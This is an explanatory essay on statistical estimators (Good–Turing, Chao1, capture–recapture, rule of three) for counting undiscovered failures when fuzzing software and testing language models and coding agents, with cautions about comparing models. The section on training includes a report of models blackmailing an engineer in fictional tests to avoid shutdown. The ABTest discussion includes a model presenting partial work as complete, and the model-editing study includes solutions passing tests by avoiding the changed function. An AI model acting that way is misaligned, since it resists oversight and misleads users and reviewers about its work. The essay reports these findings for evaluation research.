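Suppose a randomly generated task has probability p of triggering a certain kind of failure. It misses that kind with probability 1 − p, and n independent tasks all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding it at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Adding up these chances for every kind gives the number a tester should expect to find:

expected kinds found after n tasks = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

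For example, a model might have four kinds of failure, which occur in one task out of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000:

| Tasks | Expected kinds found |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.74 |
| 1,000 | 2.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.63 |

Each row has ten times as many tasks as the one before, but adds only about one kind.

In practice, the tester doesn't know the probabilities and has to work backwards from the failures. Böhme's main hypothesis is that the rare kinds of failure already found contain almost all the information about those still missing. A failure that appeared 200 times was bound to turn up, but one that appeared only once could easily have been missed, so the campaign probably missed others like it.

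### The chance of finding something new

Suppose a campaign of 1,000 tasks reveals 12 kinds of failure. Seven appeared once, three appeared twice, and the other two appeared more often. The Good–Turing estimate of the discovery probability, the chance that the next task reveals a new kind, is the number of kinds that appeared once (f₁) divided by the number of tasks:

discovery probability ≈ f₁ / n = 7 / 1,000 = 0.7 per cent

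To see why, imagine that each of the 1,000 tasks in turn had been run last. The last task would have revealed a new kind only if no other task had triggered that kind, which is true of exactly seven tasks. The 1,001st task should therefore have about a 7 in 1,000 chance of revealing a new kind. At that rate, the tester should expect to run about 143 more tasks to find the next one. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work on the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

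The discovery probability differs from the failure rate. If the two common kinds caused 87 failures between them, the model failed 100 of the 1,000 tasks, or 10 per cent. Most of its future failures would then be of kinds the tester has already seen.

### The number of kinds still missing

The Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, also uses the number of kinds that appeared twice (f₂):

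total kinds ≥ kinds found + f₁² / (2f₂) = 12 + 49 / 6 ≈ 20

The campaign has therefore missed at least eight kinds, according to this estimate. (The full formula multiplies the second term by (n − 1)/n, which makes almost no difference with 1,000 tasks.)

Assume for simplicity that all the rare kinds are equally likely, and let λ be the average number of times each one appears in 1,000 tasks. The numbers of kinds that appear zero times, once and twice should then be in the proportions 1 : λ : λ²/2. Seven kinds appeared once and three appeared twice, so λ/2 = 3/7 and λ = 6/7. The number that never appeared is 7/λ, or about eight. If some rare kinds are much rarer than others, the campaign will have missed more of them, so Chao1 is a lower bound.

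Böhme also gives a formula for the number of new kinds that m further tasks should reveal, where f₀ is the estimated number still missing:

new kinds ≈ f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁ / (n f₀ + f₁))ᵐ]

In the example, another 1,000 tasks should reveal 4.7 new kinds of failure. Those tasks would double the size of the sample, and ecologists advise against predicting beyond that point.

Böhme illustrates the methods with a week of fuzzing on `libjpeg-turbo`, an image library. The species here were paths through the program, which far outnumber crashes. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, which the estimator put at 77.6 per cent of the total, implying about 6,370 paths. After 24 hours, the implied total had dropped to about 5,200. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was too high, even though Chao1 is meant to be a lower bound, and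 the 24-hour estimate was too low. The bound holds only on average, and only if the probability of finding each path stays fixed, which it does not in AFL.

### When no task fails

If a campaign finds no failures, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. The rule of three gives a more useful answer. If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tasks all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × p ≈ 3 when p is small, so:

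upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent, because a model with a higher rate would pass all 1,000 tasks less than 5 per cent of the time. A serious failure that occurs in only one task out of 10,000 would still have a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in those 1,000 tasks.

For ordinary programs, Böhme counts paths instead of failures. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had not crashed `libjpeg-turbo`, but 447 paths had appeared only once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about seven in a million. An input that caused a new kind of crash would also take a new path, so the chance of one should be no higher.

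Language models have no useful equivalent of a path, but this matters little to the tester because the rule of three, which doesn't use paths, gives a much lower limit for the same 63.6 million inputs, about five in 100 million. Both calculations assume that the fuzzer draws its inputs independently from a fixed source.

### Comparing two searches

Capture–recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two searches. Suppose a biologist catches 50 fish in a lake, tags them and puts them back. A later catch of 40 fish includes 10 with tags. If a quarter of the second catch has tags, about a quarter of all the fish probably do, so the lake holds about 200. When two fuzzers find A and B bugs, m of them in common, the same reasoning gives:

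total bugs ≈ A × B / m

The calculation assumes that one fuzzer is equally likely to find a bug whether or not the other finds it. The estimate will be too low if both tend to find the easy bugs, because the overlap will be large, and too high if each is suited to different bugs, because the overlap will be small.

The comparison of ten Linux utilities by Shafique and colleagues shows both problems. Its 24 unique failures divide as follows:

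| | Classic fuzzing | AFL++ | Both | Total found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 7 | 10 | 0 | 17 | 7 × 10 / 0, undefined |
| Hangs | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 4 × 7 / 4 = 7 |
| All failures | 11 | 17 | 4 | 24 | 11 × 17 / 4 ≈ 47 |

These numbers include the four shared hangs, even though the caption to the study's results describes them as failures that each method "uniquely identified". The results for each utility show that every hang classic fuzzing found, in both versions of `dc` and `ptx`, was also among AFL++'s seven. The crashes found by the two methods add up to the total in every row, so no crash was found by both.

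The formula estimates that the fuzzers missed no hangs, but it always gives this result when one method finds everything the other did, and only four shared hangs are weak evidence. It gives no estimate for crashes because the methods shared none. A common correction adds 1 to each of the three numbers and subtracts 1 from the result, which gives 8 × 11 / 1 − 1 = 87 crashes. One shared crash would have reduced this estimate to 43.

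The lack of overlap probably has little to do with the number of crashes still to be found. Classic fuzzing found seven crashes. Three were in `less`, which AFL++ could not test. Another three were in libedit, which handles commands typed at a terminal, so AFL++ probably couldn't reach those either. That leaves one crash, in `dash`, that both methods had a realistic chance of finding. The two methods also varied the data and the command-line options in different ways. The combined estimate of 47 failures is no better, because it mixes the crashes with the hangs.

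*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), from Google's security research team Project Zero, makes a larger comparison between two systems that search for bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs. BigSleep uses a language model to review new code and write test cases for the bugs it finds. The comparison shows how hard it is to measure overlap, although the bugs are in V8 rather than in code written by a language model.

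| Reports from April to September 2026 | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates or intended behaviour | 37 | 45 |

The leader changes with each step of filtering. Some duplicates are hard to recognise. The reporting system closed one of Fuzzilli's reports on the day it was filed because the test case no longer caused a crash. Groß thinks the report duplicated another bug, and that the system failed to match the two because the stack trace was slightly different.

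The overlap in the final row was 25 per cent. Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate overlap, likely because developers fix a bug after the first report, before the other system can find it. Project Zero therefore tested the overlap directly, using vulnerabilities reported since 2023, and estimated it at roughly 60 per cent.

The capture–recapture estimate depends heavily on the overlap. With an overlap of 25 per cent, the estimated total is between about 100 and 180 vulnerabilities, depending on whether the percentage refers to all the bugs found or only to Fuzzilli's, and the two systems would have missed between 35 and 110. With an overlap of 60 per cent, the total is between 54 and 75, and they would have missed between 3 and 15. These figures are only illustrative, because the 60 per cent comes from a longer period. At either level of overlap, many vulnerabilities could be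 found by only one system, so Groß recommends using both.

Overlap can also be low because some findings are wrong. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports on an experiment by the vendor Echo, in which three language models searched the same open-source software. They found 121 distinct potential issues, of which 100 came from only one model, 20 from two and one from all three. If each model counts as one sample, the Chao formula gives a total of at least 288 issues (the factor (n − 1)/n is 2/3 here, too far from 1 to ignore). Echo had removed the false positives it recognised. Any that remain would probably come from a single model, so they would look like rare bugs and inflate the estimate.

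### The rising cost of each new bug

In the example with four kinds of failure, each new kind took about ten times as many tasks to find as the one before. In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, Böhme and Falk (2020) found a similar pattern in more than four CPU-years of fuzzing on almost 300 programs. With twice as many machines, a tester can find the same bugs in half the time. But to find one more bug in the same time, the tester may have to double the number of machines, then double it again for the next bug.

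They calculated that 512 machines could find the known vulnerabilities in under a minute, compared with 5 hours and 40 minutes for one machine. They estimated this by dividing the times recorded in ordinary runs, without running 512 machines, and assumed that the machines could share their progress with no overhead. A real run would have some. For some programs, each doubling of the number of machines tended to add fewer discoveries than the one before, although one program showed an unexpected late jump in coverage.

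Dai and colleagues paid 65 cents per run to test a coding agent. At that price, 1,000 tasks cost $650 and 10,000 cost $6,500. In the example, spending the extra $5,850 would reveal about one more kind of failure.

A fuzzer eventually stops finding new bugs, which testers call saturation, but the program may still contain others. Groce and Regehr have often seen a different fuzzer then find many more in the same program. They explain that some of the remaining bugs are so rare under the first fuzzer that finding them would take an impractical amount of computing, while others are bugs it cannot trigger at all. For example, Csmith cannot generate code that compares strings, so it will never find a bug in how a compiler optimises such code.

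Their own fuzzing of a compiler for Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, stalled more than once. After the first stall, new kinds of mutation exposed more bugs. They then found only a few in more than a month of fuzzing and over a billion compilations. When they added a wider set of sample programs, they quickly found several more, some in a component the earlier samples had never exercised.

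Code coverage did not show when this search was saturated, because AFL kept finding new paths while finding no bugs. Coverage can also stop rising while new bugs still appear. A measure of variety in coding tasks could mislead a tester in the same two ways.

None of the estimators can account for bugs that the fuzzer cannot reach. A generator that writes only list-slicing tasks might reach a discovery probability of 0.01 per cent, but that figure would not show how the model handles strings. Böhme states that the same limit applies when fuzzing programs, because every estimate covers only the inputs a particular fuzzer can produce.

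### Applying the estimates to language models

No published study appears to have applied these estimators to a language model's failures, so the case for using them is theoretical. Several of the estimators' assumptions also fail when the system under test is a language model.

One assumption behind the estimators is that the probability of each kind of failure stays the same throughout the campaign. A search that generates new tasks from past failures breaks this assumption, as AFL does when it mutates promising inputs. Böhme tested the estimators on six programs, with ten 100-hour AFL runs for each, and found that they worked reasonably well despite this problem. However, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) later found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the remaining risk in coverage-guided fuzzing. The chance of finding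 a particular error rises as the search gets closer to it, so a tester who relies on the estimate may stop far too early. The campaign could need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. When testing a model, a tester can avoid this bias by basing the estimates only on a separate batch of tasks, drawn from a generator whose settings do not change.

The tasks must also be independent. Suppose a tester runs 20 tasks from each of 50 templates and sees no failures. The rule of three gives a limit of 0.3 per cent for 1,000 independent tasks. But if a model tends to pass or fail all the tasks from a template together, the campaign is closer to 50 observations than to 1,000. The limit on the share of templates that fail is then 3/50, or about 6 per cent.

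Böhme's method requires the same input to always produce the same kind of result, which is rarely true of a language model. The method can handle a random program by treating its random choices as part of the input. For a model, each sample would then be one attempt at a task, including the model's random choices. The tester should draw a new task for each attempt, because ten attempts at each of 100 tasks provide less information about rare tasks than one attempt at each of 1,000.

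A single run of a coding agent can also reveal several kinds of failure at once, which makes the Good–Turing estimate too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe the same problem with code coverage. In their example, the hundredth input reaches a new part of the program, and the number of code elements covered only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 inputs gives a probability of 10.21, which is impossible. They instead count the inputs that cover at least one such element. There are three, so the estimate is 3 per cent. On eight real programs, this reduced the median error by four-fifths. If the seven kinds of failure that appeared once in the 1,000-task campaign had come from only four tasks, the estimate would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 per cent.

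The most serious difficulty is deciding which failures belong together. The estimators depend on the kinds that appeared once or twice, so a few disputed cases can change the result:

| Change to the 1,000-task example | Kinds found | Discovery probability | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0.7% | 20 |
| Merge two kinds that appeared once | 11 | 0.5% | 14 |
| Split one kind that appeared twice | 13 | 0.9% | 33 |
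| Reject two kinds that appeared once as false alarms | 10 | 0.5% | 14 |

Splitting one pair of failures raises the estimated number of missing kinds from 8 to 20. A different grouping rule can change the estimate even more. In the hypothetical list-slicing campaign, the model failed 30 of 100 tasks because of three mistakes, which appeared 17, 9 and 4 times. If the tester groups failures by mistake, every kind appeared more than once, so the discovery probability is zero and nothing seems to be missing. If each failing task counts as its own kind, all 30 kinds appeared once. The discovery probability is then 30 per cent, the same as the failure rate, and the version of Chao1 for campaigns where no kind appeared exactly twice gives a total of about 460 kinds.

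Testers can check the estimates by running more tasks. In the 1,000-task example, the prediction was about five new kinds of failure in the next 1,000 tasks. If those tasks reveal 15, at least one of the assumptions is wrong. Groce and Regehr describe another check, in which testers divide a campaign into several parts and continue until all the parts have found the same set of bugs. If two batches of 500 tasks reveal mostly different kinds of failure, the campaign has probably missed many others.

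## Can a count of unique failures show which model is more robust?

Consider two hypothetical models that attempt the same randomly generated tasks. Model A has 40 kinds of failure, and each occurs in 0.01 per cent of tasks. Model B has only 5 kinds, but each occurs in 2 per cent. If no task triggers two kinds, A fails 0.4 per cent of tasks and B fails 10 per cent, which is 25 times as often. The formula for expected discoveries gives these results:

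| Tasks | Failing tasks, A | Failing tasks, B | Kinds found, A | Kinds found, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 100 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 | 400 | 10,000 | 40.0 | 5.0 |

B has the higher expected count of unique failures until about 1,300 tasks. After that A has the higher expected count, although A is far more robust. A tester who prefers the model with fewer kinds of failure would therefore choose correctly after 1,000 tasks but wrongly after 10,000. Even at 1,000 tasks, chance would give A the higher count in about 18 per cent of campaigns. The numbers of failing tasks, 4 for A and 100 for B, are too far apart for chance to plausibly reverse their order.

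Ordinary software has the same problem. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents about 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

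*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes two purposes of testing. Debug testing looks for faults to repair, so it favours inputs that are likely to cause failures. Operational testing chooses inputs in the proportions users would supply them, so the results indicate how often the program will fail in use. Fuzzing is mostly debug testing. The paper's mathematical comparison shows that either kind of testing can leave the program more reliable after repairs than the other would. The method that finds more failures can leave the program less reliable if those failures hardly ever occur in use.

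### Conditions for a fair comparison

To compare two models by counting unique failures, a tester has to give them the same tasks and budget, apply the same oracle and grouping rule, and choose tasks that resemble real use. Breaking any of these five conditions adds errors, but the count can mislead even when all five are met, because it ignores how often each kind of failure occurs.

A search that builds new tasks from a model's failures gives each model different tasks. *ProbeAgent* generates tasks this way. Its campaigns can reveal which failures two systems share, but it compares their performance by replaying a fixed set of tasks. Without the replay, one system may have a higher count only because the search found, early on, a weakness that produces many failures.

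Equal numbers of runs do not guarantee equal budgets. In ProbeAgent's campaigns, Claude Sonnet 5 produced 105 failures with Terminus 2, an agent harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), and between 30 and 40 with each of three other harnesses. But 46 per cent of the Terminus 2 runs hit the time limit, compared with 12 to 13 per cent for the other harnesses, so a longer limit might have removed much of the difference. The Terminus 2 runs also used more input tokens, 19.8 million each compared with 3.2 to 8.6 million.

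Raw totals are misleading when one group of models has more attempts. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, covered six low-cost systems and four frontier ones. The low-cost systems lost marks on 1,508 scored components and the frontier systems on 756, so the low-cost total was about twice as high. Per 100 components, the low-cost systems lost marks on 76.2 and the frontier systems on 57.3, so the low-cost rate was only about a third higher.

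A stricter oracle can add failures without any change in the model. *SWE-Gate* (2026) checks each repair with ordinary functional tests and then with tests of constraints that a code reviewer might impose. Of the 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, 221 failed the second set. These included 67 of GPT-5.5's 227 repairs (30 per cent) and 154 of the 417 from the other three models (37 per cent). Using the stricter oracle for only one model would therefore inflate that model's failure count relative to the others.

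The same grouping rule may work better for one model than for another. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) examined 1,546 reasoning failures by twelve models and found that about half had evidence for more than one category. The share was 10.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 72.3 per cent for Neural-Chat-7b, and it tended to be higher for less accurate models. A weak model's count may therefore depend much more than a strong model's on how the judge classifies ambiguous failures.

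The last condition concerns the mix of tasks. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one reading test and 55.2 per cent on another. If four-fifths of a user's questions resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, about 84 per cent of the answers would be correct. With the opposite mix, about 62 per cent would be. Similarly, model B would be the better choice for a user whose tasks never triggered its five kinds of failure.

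The mix also determines which failures look important. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested whether coding agents follow instructions and recorded 8,440 failures. Agents broke rules that demand an action and rules that forbid or limit something at similar rates. The first sort accounted for 77.1 per cent of the failures and the second for 20.8 per cent because the benchmark tested more rules that demand an action.

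### Tasks chosen because one model failed them

Testers often keep the tasks that a model fails and discard the rest. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect on four sets of language-comprehension questions. They used an algorithm that removes any question that simple classifiers can usually answer from a chosen model's internal representations, and they repeated this for 18 models.

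Filtering against a stronger model generally made the remaining questions harder for every model, but it also changed the rankings. On one dataset, most models scored between 80 and 90 per cent before filtering, and none scored above 45 per cent after filtering against one of the strongest. With the scores so close together, a few answers could change the order. Scores fell most for models built on the same base as the model used for filtering. The filter also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed, so the comparison depended heavily on questions with doubtful answers. These models were small by current standards and did not write code, but a fuzzing campaign that keeps one model's failures selects tasks in much the same way.

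Someone who wants a particular result can exploit this. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found that changing words in the questions of a general-knowledge test could reverse the ranking of models.

Generating new tasks does not remove the bias if the templates came from the same selection. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) kept some families of problems because Claude Sonnet 5 had failed most of the trial items, and it notes that new problems from those families do not undo the choice. In the list-slicing example, a tester might keep a template because model A struggles with equal indices. Every new pair of equal indices would then count against A, while a template that exposed B's weakness might never enter the campaign.

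Selecting tasks that an agent has failed can also create an apparent improvement. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs. Modified versions then solved seven of those 83 tasks at least once, with 10 successes in 664 runs. The researchers do not credit the modifications, because a task that an agent solves one time in ten has a 43 per cent chance of staying unsolved in eight runs. Running the original agent again would probably have produced a few successes too.

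A tester can avoid most of these problems by fixing the tasks before any model attempts them. If some selection is unavoidable, comparing the selected tasks with the rejected ones will show part of its effect. *RealSWE* (2026) selected 381 coding tasks from a pool of 1,229 and compared them with the other 848. The selected tasks were not easier, smaller or more concentrated in a few projects.

### Older and newer models in ABTest

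ABTest, the campaign of 647 tasks for coding agents, breaks several of these conditions at once. Dai and colleagues ran Claude Code and Codex with a newer and an older model each:

| | Claude 4.5 Haiku (newer) | Claude 3.5 Haiku (older) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini (newer) | GPT-4o-mini (older) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 259 | 376 | 277 | 334 |
| Confirmed failures | 119 | 87 | 166 | 95 |
| Critical | 23 | 22 | 18 | 8 |
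| Missing file or result | 15 | 33 | 41 | 41 |
| Minor | 81 | 32 | 107 | 46 |

Both newer models had more confirmed failures than their predecessors but fewer alarms. The reviewers rejected 289 of the 376 alarms for Claude 3.5 Haiku, leaving 87, but only 140 of the 259 for its successor, leaving 119. An automatic count of alarms would therefore have reversed the ranking.

Most of the newer models' extra failures are minor. Without the minor failures, Claude 4.5 Haiku has 38 and Claude 3.5 Haiku has 55, so the newer model looks better. For Codex, the newer model still has more failures, with 59 compared to 49.

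The older models may also have benefited because ABTest discards incomplete runs, so a model that often gives up would have fewer chances to fail. Dai and colleagues do not report how many runs each model lost. Suppose Claude 4.5 Haiku completed all 647 tasks. The older model would then have the same failure rate if it had completed 473. The corresponding number for GPT-4o-mini is 370. Both are possible, since the numbers of alarms show only that the older models completed at least 376 and 334 runs, respectively.

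Other experiments suggest that incomplete runs can be common. *Pairing Matters* (2026) sorted 1,100 failed attempts at code repair by cause. In the largest category, with 386 cases (35.1 per cent), the agent got stuck in a loop or used up its budget. A rule like ABTest's could remove many such cases.

Removing one category can change the ranking of current models too. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of how agents handle incidents, has a class of failures called "never declared", presumably for agents that never announced the incident was over. The table gives its four models with the fewest failures:

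| Model | All failures | Without "never declared" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 125.8 | 85.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 157.2 | 136.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 170.0 | 161.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 171.1 | 125.1 |

Excluding that class moves GPT-6 Sol from fourth place to second.

Dai and colleagues' descriptions suggest that the newer models' totals may also be higher because their failures are easier to detect. Both newer models tended to do too much. Claude 4.5 Haiku kept working after it had strayed from the task and created extra files, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini pushed on to finish under pressure. Of the older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku often presented partial work as complete, and GPT-4o-mini often stopped short of what the task required. ABTest records every change, so it can easily detect an unwanted file, but it may miss a plausible false report.

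The newer and older models rarely failed the same tasks. The two Claude models shared nine failures (four critical, three with a missing file or result, and two minor). The two Codex models shared 28 (one critical, six with a missing file or result, and 21 minor). Dai and colleagues conclude that most failures are specific to a model and that the differences are systematic.

The small overlap is weaker evidence for this than it appears. A failure counted as shared only if both models failed the task in the same severity class. Each model also ran each task only once, and the same model can fail different tasks from one run to the next. Running every model twice would show how much of the difference comes from chance.

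The critical failures are better evidence, because most of them recurred in reruns. Claude's models shared only four of 41 critical cases and Codex's shared one of 25, so these models probably differ in their most serious failures. Across all severity classes, however, the models shared more failures than chance would produce. If the failures in each class were spread at random across the 647 tasks, Claude's models would share about six failures and Codex's about ten. The excess could come from difficult tasks, similar weaknesses in the models or faults in the agent's software.

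The grouping rule also affects how much the failures of different systems overlap. In *ProbeAgent*, pairs of related systems, such as the same model in different harnesses, shared an average of 0.67 failure groups, compared with 0.19 for other pairs. A stricter standard for splitting groups reduced these averages to 0.44 and 0.07. Because systems tend to share fewer groups when the groups are finer, a small overlap does not by itself show that two systems fail for different reasons.

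### Severity

A single rare failure can outweigh many common ones. If failures of kind i occur with probability pᵢ and each costs the user cᵢ, then:

expected cost per task = Σ pᵢ × cᵢ

Suppose the user loses one minute each time model B fails. The expected time lost is 5 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.1 minutes per task. Suppose 39 of model A's 40 kinds of failure also lose the user one minute, but the fortieth deletes files that take 1,000 minutes to replace. The expected time lost with A is 39 × 0.0001 × 1 + 0.0001 × 1,000, or about 0.104 minutes per task. The user loses about the same amount of time on average with either model, although B fails 25 times as often. A campaign of 1,000 tasks would probably miss the failure that deletes files.

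The harm a bug would cause is hard to estimate, so testers usually sort bugs into categories. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) classifies each bug by its impact, from cosmetic to data corruption, whether it is silent or loud, how widely it would affect users, and whether it threatens security. Silent bugs deserve particular attention because users cannot correct a wrong result they do not notice.

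Severity also depends on the user. If an agent adds a sentence to a pass/fail report, the fault is minor when a person reads the report, but the extra sentence could stop a program that expects a single word. If a tester and the users cannot agree on how much weight to give failures of different severity, the tester can report a separate failure rate for each severity class. Frankl and colleagues leave severity out of their calculations but note that a tester could apply the calculations to each class separately.

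### Training on the failures found

Developers can lower a count by training the model on the failing cases. The count will fall whether the model learns a general skill or learns only to handle those cases and close variants. The retraining experiment with image classifiers does not show how far the improvement would extend beyond the training cases in language models.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a narrow repair, although it concerns ethical behaviour instead of code. Anthropic researchers wanted to stop models from taking harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate of harmful actions fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. It fell to about 3 per cent when the assistant in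 the examples also explained its ethical reasoning.

Training on scenarios similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Training on conversations in which the assistant advised a user about an ethical dilemma improved the test results just as much with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and also improved results in the broader assessment.

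Evidence from code is also mixed. Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, compared seven methods of teaching three small models about changes to programming functions, such as a new name for Python's `tuple`. Most of the methods alter a model's weights directly. The edited models found a working solution within five attempts for 23 to 69 per cent of new problems that involved a changed function, but many of these solutions passed the tests by avoiding that function.

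The edits also caused new failures. On problems unrelated to the changed functions, success within five attempts fell from 100 per cent to between 28 and 94 per cent, depending on the model and method. When Chhetri and colleagues made many edits in succession, most combinations of method and model solved almost no problems. A tester who reran only the original failing cases would miss these new failures.

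*A Multi-Dataset Evaluation of Models for Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) reports a similar limit for two older models. Training improved their repairs on code like the training examples, but the advantage dropped sharply on unfamiliar code.

*PreciseCoder* (2026) is evidence that training a model to fix a narrow kind of fault can also improve it on broader tasks. The training examples contained only single-line faults in single-file programs, and the training rewarded precise corrections as well as passing tests. After this training, a 9-billion-parameter model resolved 32.7 per cent of issues in full software projects, up from 25.9 per cent. Training that rewarded only passing unit tests raised the figure to 28.1 per cent.

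A larger, 27-billion-parameter model improved less, from 67.9 to 70.8 per cent, but it also became less likely to damage correct code. When the researchers fixed each project before the agent started, the original model still broke 11.0 per cent of the projects, compared with 8.9 per cent after the precise training and 13.1 per cent after training for unit tests alone. How broadly training improves a model therefore depends partly on what the training rewards, as well as on which failures it includes.

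To distinguish a general repair from a narrow one, testers need failures that the developers did not train on. Random variants are not enough if they come from the same templates. For the weakness with equal indices, a developer could train on three of the five list-slicing templates and test on the other two. If the count falls on the first three and stays the same on the other two, the model has probably learned those three templates without learning how to handle equal indices. The developer could also test the model on unrelated tasks to check whether the training caused new failures.

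### What the count adds

Two models can have the same failure rate even if one makes a single mistake repeatedly and the other makes many different mistakes. Suppose model C fails 10 per cent of tasks, like B, but has 1,000 kinds of failure that each occur in 0.01 per cent. Five successful repairs would remove all of B's failures but lower C's failure rate only from 10 to 9.95 per cent. A developer can use the count, together with the frequency of each kind, to decide whether to fix particular weaknesses or look for a broader change.

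Huang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.864 between the number of groups of failures and the average error rate across the models they compared. They interpret this as a sign that the number of groups measures the diversity of a model's failures. But a model that fails more often also has more failures to group, which could produce the correlation by itself.

Comparing equal numbers of failures would distinguish between these explanations. In the opening example, a random sample of 40 failures from A would contain about 25 kinds, while a sample of 40 from B would contain all five of its kinds. A's failures are more varied, although collecting 40 of them takes about 10,000 tasks, compared with 400 for B.

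A list of unique failures is also useful for regression testing, which checks whether an update has brought back an old problem. One or two cases from each group can replace thousands of near-duplicates. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) studies how to choose such small sets from the records of past runs. It evaluates each set only on later runs, so the results being predicted cannot influence the selection. It also found that the tasks newer models solve and older ones failed are mostly among the easiest. A regression set therefore needs new cases from time to time, or it will test mainly for mistakes that models no longer make.

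### What to report beside the count

One campaign can both find faults and estimate how often they occur, if the tester corrects for the choice of tasks. Zhao describes a method called importance sampling, which tests likely failures more often than they occur in use and then weights the results to compensate. Suppose equal indices occur in 1 per cent of real slicing tasks, but the tester makes them half of a 100-task campaign. The model fails 20 of the 50 tasks with equal indices and one of the other 50. The raw failure rate is 21 per cent, while the weighted estimate for real use is:

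0.01 × 20/50 + 0.99 × 1/50 = 0.0238, or about 2.4 per cent

The estimate is uncertain because nearly all of the second term comes from one failure, but it measures something that the raw rate does not. It also depends on knowing that equal indices make up 1 per cent of real tasks.

The name of the system under test should include the harness as well as the model. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested how agents respond when a user insists on something that the project's documentation contradicts. Gemini 3.5 Flash silently went along with the user in three of six replies when run in Gemini CLI, and in all six when run in another harness, OpenCode. Six replies are too few for a firm estimate. However, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) also found that each of three harnesses had its own pattern of failures, whichever model it ran.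 One usually stopped when stuck, another accepted plausible but wrong solutions, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. The paper recommends publishing the failure categories and the tokens used per solved task alongside the pass rate.

Results should also report reviewers' disagreements. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), two reviewers judged the same 35 suspected failures and agreed on 28. One counted 23 as real failures and the other 20, so the choice of reviewer alone could change the count by three.

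A useful comparison would therefore include:

| Information | What it lets the reader check |
|---|---|
| Model version, harness and settings | Whether another tester can repeat the campaign |
| How the tester chose the tasks, and whose failures influenced the choice | Bias against a particular model |
| Tasks, attempts, time limits and incomplete runs for each system | Whether every system had the same chances to fail |
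| Failure rate, weighted by real use where possible | How often users would meet a failure |
| False alarms found and agreement between reviewers | Whether the failures are real |
| Grouping rule, and the count under at least one other rule | How far the count depends on the rule |
| Number of failures in each group, by severity | Whether a few common or serious failures dominate |
| Results on tasks kept out of training | Whether repairs extend beyond the known failures |

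The comparison also needs a measure of uncertainty that treats the task as the unit. EverydayBench drew 77 tasks at random from its 77, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference between the two groups of systems. It did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95 per cent of the results as the plausible range. The researchers call a type of failure more frequent in one group only if that range excludes zero. This prevents a few unusual tasks from deciding the comparison unnoticed. The same procedure works for a difference in failure rates between two models. It is less reliable for a count of unique failures, because drawing the same task again adds no new kinds of failure.

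Zhao argues that a claim about reliability should also specify the users and the limit on the failure rate. In one of his examples, the operator of a model that handles billing disputes would accept a version only if tests showed, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 2.5 per cent of conversations contained a serious failure. By the rule of three, about 120 independent conversations without such a failure would be enough, provided they resembled the customers' real disputes and the oracle could recognise a serious failure.
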